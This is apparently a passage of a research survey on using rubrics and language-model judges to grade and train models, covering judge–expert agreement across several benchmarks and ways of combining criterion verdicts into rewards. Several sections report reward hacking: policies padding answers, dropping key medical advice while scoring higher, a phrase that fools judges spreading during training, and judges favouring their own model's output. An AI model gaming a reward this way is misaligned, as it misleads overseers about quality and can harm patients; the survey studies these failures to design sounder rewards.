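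No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reexamining borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, no judge could do much better than GPT-4.1 did, because some of the variation in the physicians' judgments would be random.

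Physicians also disagreed far more about mediocre replies than about clearly good ones. The disagreement rate was 38.5% for replies with a pass rate below one half and 1.9% for replies that passed almost unanimously. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because a pass rate near 100% leaves little room for disagreement. But it matters for training because the rollouts in a GRPO group come from one policy and tend to resemble each other, so the verdicts that separate them are probably often the borderline ones.

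*JHealthBench-L*, a later study, gives a sense of how this affects scores. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a macro-F1 of 0.756. When their verdicts became scores for 78 whole cases, the scores differed by 0.235 on average. That is close to the 0.25 gap between replies B and C in the ibuprofen example, so swapping one physician for another could reverse which rollout the update favours. The Japanese study also tried its graders in English on 52 original HealthBench cases. The graders reached 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between the physicians. On this small sample, the models were somewhat worse than the physicians.

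Model graders also differ from each other. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) took HealthBench answers from OpenAI's o3, used another model to insert errors into them, and had three strong graders from different families judge whether the original or the altered answer scored higher. All three agreed on the result (win, tie or loss) for only 37.7% of the pairs. Every grader's most common result was a tie, which suggests that the criteria didn't cover many of the inserted errors. Measuring agreement with physicians on each criterion can't detect this problem, because the physicians judge the same criteria.

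### Lawyers, scientists and office workers

Other developers soon applied HealthBench's method to other professions. OpenAI also tested graders in two quite different settings, one of them shortly before HealthBench came out.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance. Scale AI, a data company, recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with weights from −10 to +10 as in HealthBench. The lawyers held a law degree, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years of experience. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and several models each grade replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks.

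*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's counterpart to HealthBench, covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its 38 annotators, most with a doctorate, an MBA or a similar qualification, spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks, writing the question and the criteria and then grading the replies of three models. Two other people with the same expertise regraded 1,127 of the 7,347 verdicts.

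*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), built at OpenAI, tests how well models can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, a tree that ends in hundreds of yes/no items. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items in all. Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so the team hand-graded attempts at only five papers and used those grades to test automated judges.

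OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons instead of criteria. People in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, supplied real work products. Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's product with a person's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI trained a grader to make the same choice on the 220 tasks it released. Agreement is 100% when the grader and the expert choose the same way, 0% when they choose opposite ways, and 50% when only one of them declares a tie.

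The table sets the five side by side:

| Benchmark | Measure | Expert with expert | Model with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | macro-F1 | 0.57–0.73 by theme | 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| PRBench | macro-F1 | 0.813 | 0.801 (o4-mini) |
| ProfBench | macro-F1 | about 0.96 | 0.792 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| PaperBench | F1 | – | 0.83 (o3-mini) |
| GDPval | agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% (grader built on GPT-5) |

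The macro-F1 for ProfBench's experts is converted from the kappa of 0.912 that Wang and colleagues report. When two raters return "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2. The Japanese physicians fit this rule well, with a kappa of 0.512 corresponding to a macro-F1 of 0.756.

On PRBench, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini matched the experts, with macro-F1 scores of 0.802 and 0.801 and slightly higher kappa than the experts had. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly behind at 0.765. On ProfBench, the best judge had almost the same macro-F1 as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but the experts agreed with each other nearly perfectly, so the judge was far behind them. A judge can therefore match experts because it is good or because the experts disagree a lot, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

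The ProfBench experts may have agreed so well because their criteria are narrow. One finance criterion checks whether a memo states that breaking a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, which a careful reader can settle by looking for the sentence. On HealthBench, three models voted on the consensus criteria and classed 70.3% as normative, meaning they call for a value judgment, though the models agreed only moderately on the labels.

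PaperBench's judge, o3-mini, scored 0.83, while random verdicts scored 0.49. The benchmark treats its human grades as the truth, so the judge's score can't be compared with a human score. Starace and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than an expert. Price was part of the reason they chose o3-mini, as it was for Scale AI's choice of judge. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.84 but cost about $830 per paper, against $66 for o3-mini.

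The GDPval percentages look low partly because of how the measure treats ties. A grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50%, so both percentages are best read as distances above 50%. The grader's distance is about three quarters of a second expert's. The grader also did worse on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own output.

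Wang and colleagues measured this kind of favouritism. For each of the three models whose replies they had graded, they calculated how much more generous the judge was than the human annotators, then took the gap between the largest and smallest values. GPT-4.1 was about 5 points too generous to all three, for a gap of only 0.9. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano was 14.5 points too harsh on o3 and 0.7 points too harsh on Grok 4, for a gap of 13.8. The gap is the more useful number for training, because GRPO cancels an error that is the same for every rollout. However, the gap is measured across three different models, while the rollouts in a GRPO group come from a single policy.

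### Experts who dispute the criteria

The comparisons so far take the rubric as given and measure whether two graders apply it alike. Experts also disagree about what belongs in the rubric. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the annotators' criteria as needing improvement at some stage. PRBench measured agreement only after a second expert had reviewed each rubric, and an independent expert then accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Yet experts still disagreed about whether replies met those criteria, with a kappa of only 0.589.

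Some of the trouble comes from how people write criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) had a model inspect the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark with 525 cases from clinicians' work. The model flagged 29.6% of the criteria as combining several demands and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. According to the paper, these rates depend strongly on which model inspects the rubrics, so they suggest a problem but don't reliably measure how common it is.

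*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying vague rubrics without any human labels made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. A developer who checks a judge only against other judges would mistake this for progress. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For task quality, a fairly objective criterion, the average correlation between a model and a person was 0.418, compared with 0.474 between two people. On two more subjective criteria, the models reached only 58% and 66% of the human level.

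One reason may be that human graders know things that nobody wrote down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed most with people where the rubric describes something visible in the text. They agreed less where a grade depends on a convention, such as judging an English learner's essay by comparison with other learners' essays. The study couldn't separate this explanation from others, such as a tendency among models to avoid giving top marks.

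Whether a grader passes also depends on how the comparison with people is set up. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* shows that comparing a judge with the average of three people, while comparing the people with each other one pair at a time, can make the judge look better than it is. Averaging removes much of the human noise from the judge's target, but the pairwise human comparison keeps it. On task quality, this mismatch put the judges above the human level, and a matched comparison put them below it.

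The pass rule in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* has a different weakness. Three chief physicians judged 159 replies, and their majority vote was the answer key. The grader passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the reviewers' values, or if its 95% confidence interval included their mean. A smaller sample widens the interval, so the second condition makes it easier for a mediocre grader to pass. Still, most of these studies don't state a pass rule.

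### A fixed test and a changing policy

All these checks use replies collected in advance, mostly from finished models writing in their ordinary way. A policy's replies become less like these during training, and Zhao and colleagues found that a judge can do well on the collected replies and still accept empty answers.

Suppose a certain phrase always makes the judge wrongly mark a criterion as "met", and one test reply in a thousand contains it. The phrase lowers the judge's agreement with experts by at most 0.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 on ProfBench varied by up to 0.2 points between identical runs, so nobody would notice the drop. Reinforcement learning can then spread the phrase to nearly all rollouts, by which point the measured agreement applies to replies the policy no longer writes.

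Longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional adjusts its score for length. On ProfBench, turning up GPT-5's verbosity setting made its reports 32.4% longer and raised the score by only 1.1 points. But that setting only makes the model wordier, whereas training favors the kind of extra text that raises the score most. Starace and colleagues list tests with deliberately deceptive submissions as future work.

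A simple improvement is to check the judge on rollouts from the training run itself. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this with its reward judge, GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers drew ten rollouts from each of ten checkpoints between training steps 20 and 200, and two of them graded the same 664 criteria by hand. The judge agreed with them on 89.3% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.76. This is better evidence than a test on other models' replies. But the graders were the paper's own authors, and the agreement rate pools all ten checkpoints, so it could be this high even if the judge had started to fail near step 200.

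## Rubrics as Rewards, and how the points are added up

HealthBench grades finished models by adding up points over written criteria. Two months after HealthBench's release, *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, used the same kind of sum as a training reward. It later appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Many of the 2026 papers on rubric training start from the paper's scoring rule and try to fix it.

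### Writing a rubric from a reference answer

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria by hand, which would cost too much for tens of thousands of training prompts. The Scale AI team instead had models write a rubric for each prompt from its reference answer, using GPT-4o for 20,166 medical prompts and OpenAI's o3-mini for 20,625 science prompts. The prompts came from public sets of reasoning problems. Each rubric was meant to have 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check without specialist knowledge. The average was 7.5, so most rubrics were near the minimum.

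One published example concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for such doses), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. In shortened wording, the rubric is:

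| Criterion | Class | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | essential | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | important | 4 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | important | 3 |
| Explains what the base deficit means | optional | 2 |
| Does not mention the risk of correcting too fast | pitfall | −1 |

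For training, the team replaced these points with one weight per class: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. The pitfall weight is positive because they phrase pitfalls so that a good answer meets them, as in "The response avoids misinformation". The bicarbonate pitfall is phrased the opposite way, so a judge that read it literally would reward an answer for leaving out the risk.

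### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Rubrics as Rewards compared explicit aggregation, the weighted sum of separate verdicts, with implicit aggregation, in which the judge read the whole rubric with its class labels and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. The training code rescaled that score to between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights, but it hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

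The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At 7.5 criteria per rubric, the judge gives about 120 verdicts per prompt under explicit aggregation and 16 scores under implicit aggregation.

Rubrics as Rewards compared rubrics written for each prompt with three main alternatives. In "Direct-Likert", the judge saw only the prompt and the answer and gave a score from 1 to 10. In "Reference-Likert", it also saw the reference answer. The third used one generic rubric for every prompt, with criteria such as conciseness, and did worse than the rubrics written for each prompt.

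Implicit aggregation did best, beating Direct-Likert by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions. Both figures are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The lead over Reference-Likert was small but consistent. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from the model learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because it is multiple choice.

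A smaller experiment separates the effects of the rubric and the reference. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric rewards used implicit aggregation.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Overall score with the reference | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0 |
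| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9 |

About two thirds of the total gain came from showing the judge a reference. The researchers say even their weakest rubric version clearly beat the reference comparison, but the margin in the table is 0.3 points. The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', as long as the model had a reference to work from.

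Rubrics also helped weaker judges. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points, the largest gain for any judge. Across all judges, scores ranged from 25.0 to 27.9 with rubrics and from 22.0 to 25.4 without.

The details of the rubric had a modest effect on the score. The full rubrics gave a score of 37.2. Removing the pitfalls did not change it, removing the class labels raised it to 38.8, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. The researchers suggest that models are poor at guessing which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write are too vague to help. Pitfalls phrased in the wrong direction, like the one about bicarbonate, could also be part of the reason that removing them made no difference.

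### Checklists for following instructions

The same month, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to everyday instructions. The team started with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each one, four small Qwen models wrote answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the ways such answers could fail. Each possible failure became a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100.

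Although the items are yes/no questions, the judge scores them from 0 to 100, and each item's score is the average of 25 samples. If a short program can test an item, such as a required keyword, its result counts for half of that item's score. The weighted mean over the items decides which of two answers is better. The policy learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and needs no new rollouts during training. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, not the size of the gap between their scores. To remove pairs that were too similar, the researchers kept only the 40% with the largest difference on at least one item.

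On InFoBench, which measures the share of an instruction's requirements that an answer meets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with checklist feedback. With the same judge but no checklist, it fell to 76.1, so the checklist mattered. The best reward model nearly matched the checklist, at 83.5. On IFEval, a test of constraints that programs can check, the checklist was the only feedback that raised the average, from 77.3 to 78.6. But on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, one of the reward models did much better than the checklist. The instruction-following results mostly support the paper's title, but the AlpacaEval result shows that it is too strong.

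Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable answer as one that gets a "yes" on every item. Their weighted mean doesn't enforce this, because an answer can fail one item and make up for it on the others. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself, so they added a maximum-weight item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly.

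### What finer criteria gain and cost

Atomic criteria give the reward more levels, so GRPO can separate more rollouts. A pass/fail verdict has two levels, while the six positive criteria of the bicarbonate rubric allow 21 different totals.

Finer criteria also average out some of the judge's errors. By the formula of Bhattarai and colleagues, the positive weights 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 give 22²/88 = 5.5 effective criteria. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the weighted average has less than a fifth of the variance of the error on a single criterion.

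But the errors are probably not independent. The first criterion requires the formula and the fourth requires the steps that follow from it, so a judge that misreads the calculation is likely to get both wrong. If the two errors always occur together, the pair acts like one criterion with 8 points, and the effective number drops to about 4.1. The pair also counts the same arithmetic twice, giving it 8 of the 22 points, more than the safe dose gets.

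The obvious fix is to merge overlapping criteria, but a merged criterion can be hard to judge. The fourth criterion already combines two demands, the steps to 780 mEq and the reduced dose, and the rubric has no rule for an answer that meets only one of them. Finer criteria avoid this but require more calls to the judge. Research on finer rubrics therefore tends to move the problem from how the criteria are worded to how their verdicts are combined.

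### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Here are two possible answers to the bicarbonate question. Answer A applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's values and explains the base deficit. It recommends giving the full 780 mEq in four hours and includes no warning. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains that a faster correction is dangerous, but shows no calculation.

With the published points, answer B gets 5 + 4 = 9 of 22, or 0.409. Answer A also gets 0.409, from 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9. If the judge accepts A's arithmetic as meeting the fourth criterion, A gets 12 of 22, or 0.545. So A, which recommends five times the reference dose, scores at least as well as B, the safe answer. If we instead use the class weights from training and read the pitfall as a requirement to mention the risk, B leads 0.49 to 0.38. But if the judge accepts A's arithmetic, A leads 0.51 to 0.49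 even with those weights.

Easy criteria can compensate for a missed critical one. Raising the weight of the dose criterion helps, but the other positive criteria could still offset a miss unless that weight exceeded their combined 17 points. The others would then hardly affect the score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures what a policy does with this opportunity. The study trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps of GRPO on medical prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large public collection. During training, Doubao-mini judged each criterion separately, and the reward was the usual weighted sum. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was used for testing.

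The tests used two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on criteria written for the individual conversation, the same kind used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which training never used.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two judges from different model families, comparing answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs.

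The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore drop its main advice, mention one more medical term and still get a higher reward.

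The experiments gave less support to other explanations. Appropriateness was still 27.1 when answers were 42% shorter, and changing the weights gave 25.3. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the policy from learning much. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, gave 66.3, better than the untrained model, so the prompts and data were not the cause. Changing how the criteria combine did help.

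### Groups of criteria that must all hold

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a task. For medical triage these might be ruling out emergencies, working up the case and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if all its criteria hold:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k S_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

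Here *W* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in a group, and *S* is 1 if every criterion in the group holds and 0 otherwise. Before training, a model groups the criteria once and rewrites each group as one description. The judge then gives a single verdict on each description.

If the verdicts in a group are independent, the expected gain from improving one criterion is proportional to the chance that all the others are met. In a group of three, if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, going from never meeting the third to always meeting it adds 81% of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the policy meets each of the other two only 20% of the time, the same improvement adds 4%. The policy therefore gains almost nothing from meeting one easy criterion when it usually fails the others, and much more from meeting the last criterion it lacks.

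The bicarbonate rubric splits naturally into a dosing group (the 150 mEq, the reason for a partial dose and the risk) with a weight of 10 and a calculation group with a weight of 13. Answer B meets the whole dosing group and gets 10/23 (0.435). Answer A gets 0 if the judge is strict about the fourth criterion and 13/23 (0.565) if the judge is lenient. Grouping prevents compensation only within a group, so ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. A suitable clause for the calculation group would be that the answer presents 780 mEq as the dose to give.

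The medical results for the 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, one group only | 36.9 | 33.5 |

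In medicine, implicit aggregation did as well as ProRubric without any regrouping, so it is the easiest remedy to try there. *Rubrics as Rewards* also found that implicit aggregation beat the sum. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The science criteria require derivations, and a judge reading the whole list at once may have too much to check.

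Putting all the criteria in one group matched ProRubric on appropriateness, but it left so few reward levels that every rollout got the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups, and the policy learned nothing from those. Giving partial credit within each group of criteria worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the researchers don't claim that strict conjunction is better.

Every trained version in the table still scores far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Because the groups' points are added together, extra material keeps earning points, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The effect of a weighted sum also depends on the domain. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. All of these scores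 come from model judges, and no physician read the trained policies' answers.

### Gates on essential criteria

A stricter design makes the whole reward depend on the essential criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built this for questions about images at Huawei. Their method, RLR³, labels each criterion "essential" or "additional". It computes a weighted sum over all of them and then sets the reward to zero in either of two cases:

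- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5
- at least two essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1, where 1 is full credit

In the bicarbonate example, this gate would give both answers zero, because A fails the dose criterion and B fails the formula criterion. The dangerous answer no longer scores higher, but the safe one gets no credit either. If every rollout in the group fails some essential criterion, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

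RLR³ also stretches the scores on each criterion within a group of rollouts. If three transcriptions of a document score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 for similarity to the original, the scores become 0.5, 0.71 and 1, which makes the differences easier to learn from. The gate uses the stretched scores, so by the published formulas, any rollout that scores below the group's best on two essential criteria gets zero, even if it originally scored 0.98 on both and the best score was 0.99.

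A program checks the criterion where possible. A language model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. This covers about 61% of the criteria in the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their judge. The same model judges the remaining criteria, but it can't see the image and so can't answer the question itself.

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a vision-language model, was trained on three datasets, once with RLR³ and once with a reward that checks only the final answer. With RLR³ instead of the final-answer reward, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7 on one dataset, from 76.4 to 78.1 on another and from 77.4 to 78.2 on the third. The untrained model scored 73.5. These comparisons change the rubric, the checking and the gate together, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

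*RUBAS* (2026), a reward design for making AI agents safer, divides the rubric into dimensions and limits the effect of a failed gate to one of them. Violating a strict criterion, such as a rule about unsafe tool use, gives only that criterion's dimension a penalty score. The other dimensions still count in the weighted average, so an all-zero group is less likely, but high scores on those dimensions can offset more of the penalty.

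### Criteria that depend on other criteria

A gate treats a few criteria as conditions for all the others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead links individual criteria to each other. For instance, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for a missing medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. In the paper's method, GEAR, a model draws these links for each rubric before training. A "prerequisite" link is weak or strong, and an "activation" link determines whether a criterion applies.

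The judge gives each criterion *i* a score *p* between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. It then adjusts the score for each parent *j*, meaning each criterion that *i* depends on:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

The factor λ is the share of a criterion's credit that is kept if its parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence but 0.1 for the facts it depends on. With a strong link, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. With a weak link it is about 0.58, and with no link it stays at 0.9. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

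Lv and colleagues compared this with a plain sum and with a hard gate, which uses the same links but removes all credit when a parent fails. A stronger judge than the one used in training graded the answers, and the scores are averages over HealthBench, a writing benchmark and a legal benchmark.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
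| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Random links did slightly worse than no links on HealthBench, which suggests that the content of the links matters, not just the smaller scores. A simpler alternative is to write the conditions into the criteria and keep the plain sum. Averaged over both policies, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR, so better wording alone gave more than half of GEAR's improvement.

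Two annotators examined 180 of the links and accepted 91.7% of them, but this check doesn't measure how many links the model missed. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the facts were correct.

### Why the results on hard conditions conflict

Lv and colleagues' hard gate did worse than a plain sum, but the all-or-nothing groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did better than a plain sum, even on coverage. Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with a check of the final answer, not with a sum, so its gains don't resolve the conflict between these results.

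One likely reason is the judge's accuracy. A hard condition turns one wrong verdict into a large loss of reward. If errors are independent, a judge that is right 95% of the time passes a perfect answer on two essential criteria 90% of the time, compared with 64% for a judge that is right 80% of the time. Yu and colleagues trained their judge for the task, and it was right on 95.0% of held-out criteria, with about three criteria per prompt. Lv and colleagues used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench rubrics, which averaged 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links. On human-labelled cases, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

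ProRubric partly avoids the problem by having the judge give one verdict on a whole group, so separate errors don't multiply. The judge can still be wrong about the group, and it has more to check in each call.

The studies also measure different things. Lv and colleagues report scores on rubrics much like those in training, and a policy can raise such scores by adding material. Neither study reports testing GEAR on the consensus criteria that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used to show the damage from a plain sum. That test would be useful because GEAR still adds up the criteria that have no links.

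### Equal weights that don't count equally

Even in a plain weighted sum, a criterion's influence may not match its weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that return a continuous score, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score on answers that meet it minus the average on answers that don't. A judge may score a required keyword with much higher confidence than tone, which gives the keyword a larger gain and more influence on the total.

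Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 4 and 4 and a weight of one third each. An answer that meets only the last two scores 2.7, while an answer that meets only the first scores 6.7, so the second answer wins although it meets fewer criteria. Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between any two answers into the difference there would be if all gains were equal, the effect of the unequal gains, and the judge's remaining noise. In this example, equal gains would put the first answer ahead by 3.1, but the unequal gains favour the second by 7.1, so the second leads by 4 before noise.

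Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the ordering worse, even when the researchers used the correct labels to calculate the gains. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric, a labelled dataset. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies that criterion's noise. Unequal gains can help when the better answer happens to meet the criteria with large gains. Pairs where the imbalance helped were in the right order 99.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% where it hurt.

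Their alternative limits extreme scores without equalising the gains. For each group of rollouts, it sorts all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips every score to the range between the two medians. This raised the figure on PointRubric from 75.3% to 77.2%, and on a harder set with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, from 37.0% to 42.1%. On PointRubric's separate test questions, though, the stronger judge did slightly better with raw scores, 81.6% against 81.0%. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B helped more than clipping did on PointRubric, raising the raw-score figure from 75.3% to 84.9%.

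Yes/no verdicts did badly on this test, putting only 31.4% of the PointRubric groups in the right order with Mistral-7B and 62.8% with the stronger judge, because many answers got the same total. This is a drawback of the usual atomic rubric. The weights supplied with PointRubric didn't reliably help either. Compared with equal weights, they lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. This fits the other findings on weights. Removing the class labels did no harm in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and changing the weights didn't restore appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

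Clipping gave the best training result of the three continuous rewards. On WritingBench, a test of long-form writing, Mistral-7B scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. But the ranking tests define the correct order by the number of criteria met, so they assume that meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. Clipping can therefore make the sum more accurate even if the sum is the wrong thing to maximise. Writing is also the only domain where the plain sum improved appropriateness.

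### Treating criteria as exam questions

Two answers with the same total may have met quite different criteria, and exam designers have long had the same difficulty with test scores. Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to rubrics. Each rollout has a hidden quality *z*, and each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which describes how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. The probability that the rollout meets the criterion is

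$$P = F\big(a\,(z - b)\big)$$

where *F* is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when quality and difficulty are the same. The reward is an estimate of *z* from the whole pattern of verdicts.

Sina's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026), a Chinese press report on the paper, describes an example with five criteria ordered by difficulty. One answer meets the four easiest and another meets the four hardest, so both get 0.80 when the points are added up, but the estimated quality is 1.00 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

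If *F* is the logistic curve, which is common in machine learning, difficulty doesn't affect the ranking, and the method is again a weighted count of met criteria. The paper instead uses the cumulative normal distribution, under which difficulty does affect the ranking. For example, two criteria might both have discrimination 1, with difficulties 0 and 2. If the prior on quality is standard normal, the most probable quality is about 0.62 for an answer that meets only the hard criterion and 0.43 for one that meets only the easy one. With the logistic curve, the two estimates are equal.

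A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion. According to Sina, training keeps updating these values because a criterion that was hard for the early policy may become easy later. The method can also reduce calls to the judge by checking only the most informative criteria, usually those whose difficulty is close to the quality of the current answers. A criterion that every rollout meets, or that none does, doesn't help determine which rollout is better.

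The method depends on two assumptions that the other 2026 studies give reasons to doubt. The first is that, once quality is known, the verdict on one criterion carries no information about another. Lv and colleagues built GEAR because criteria often depend on one another. The second is that quality is a single number, and that a higher number makes every criterion more likely to be met. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same training run raised scores on one set of medical criteria and lowered them on another, which a single number can't describe.

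A criterion's difficulty is also different from its importance. Rewarding difficulty works against compensation when the critical criterion is a hard triage decision. But when the critical criterion is easy, such as telling the parent of a feverish newborn to see a doctor today, a response would lose less for omitting it than for omitting something difficult but minor.

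## RubricHub and the question of who writes the rubric

Every rule for adding up points takes the criteria as given, but somebody has to write them. On ProfBench, professionals spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing the question and grading three replies. At ten hours a task, 110,000 prompts would take about 550 people a year. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covered about that many prompts by having language models write the criteria.

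The team, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and three universities, took the prompts from public collections. Medicine and science each supply 27.1% of them, instruction following 20.9% and writing 15.9%, and general chat makes up the rest. Medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each.

### From a draft to a sharpened criterion

The pipeline has three stages:

1. **Drafting.** A model sees the prompt, a sample answer and a list of principles, for example that each criterion should test one thing. It writes 3 to 25 criteria with weights of up to 10. The sample answer keeps the criteria close to what real answers contain.
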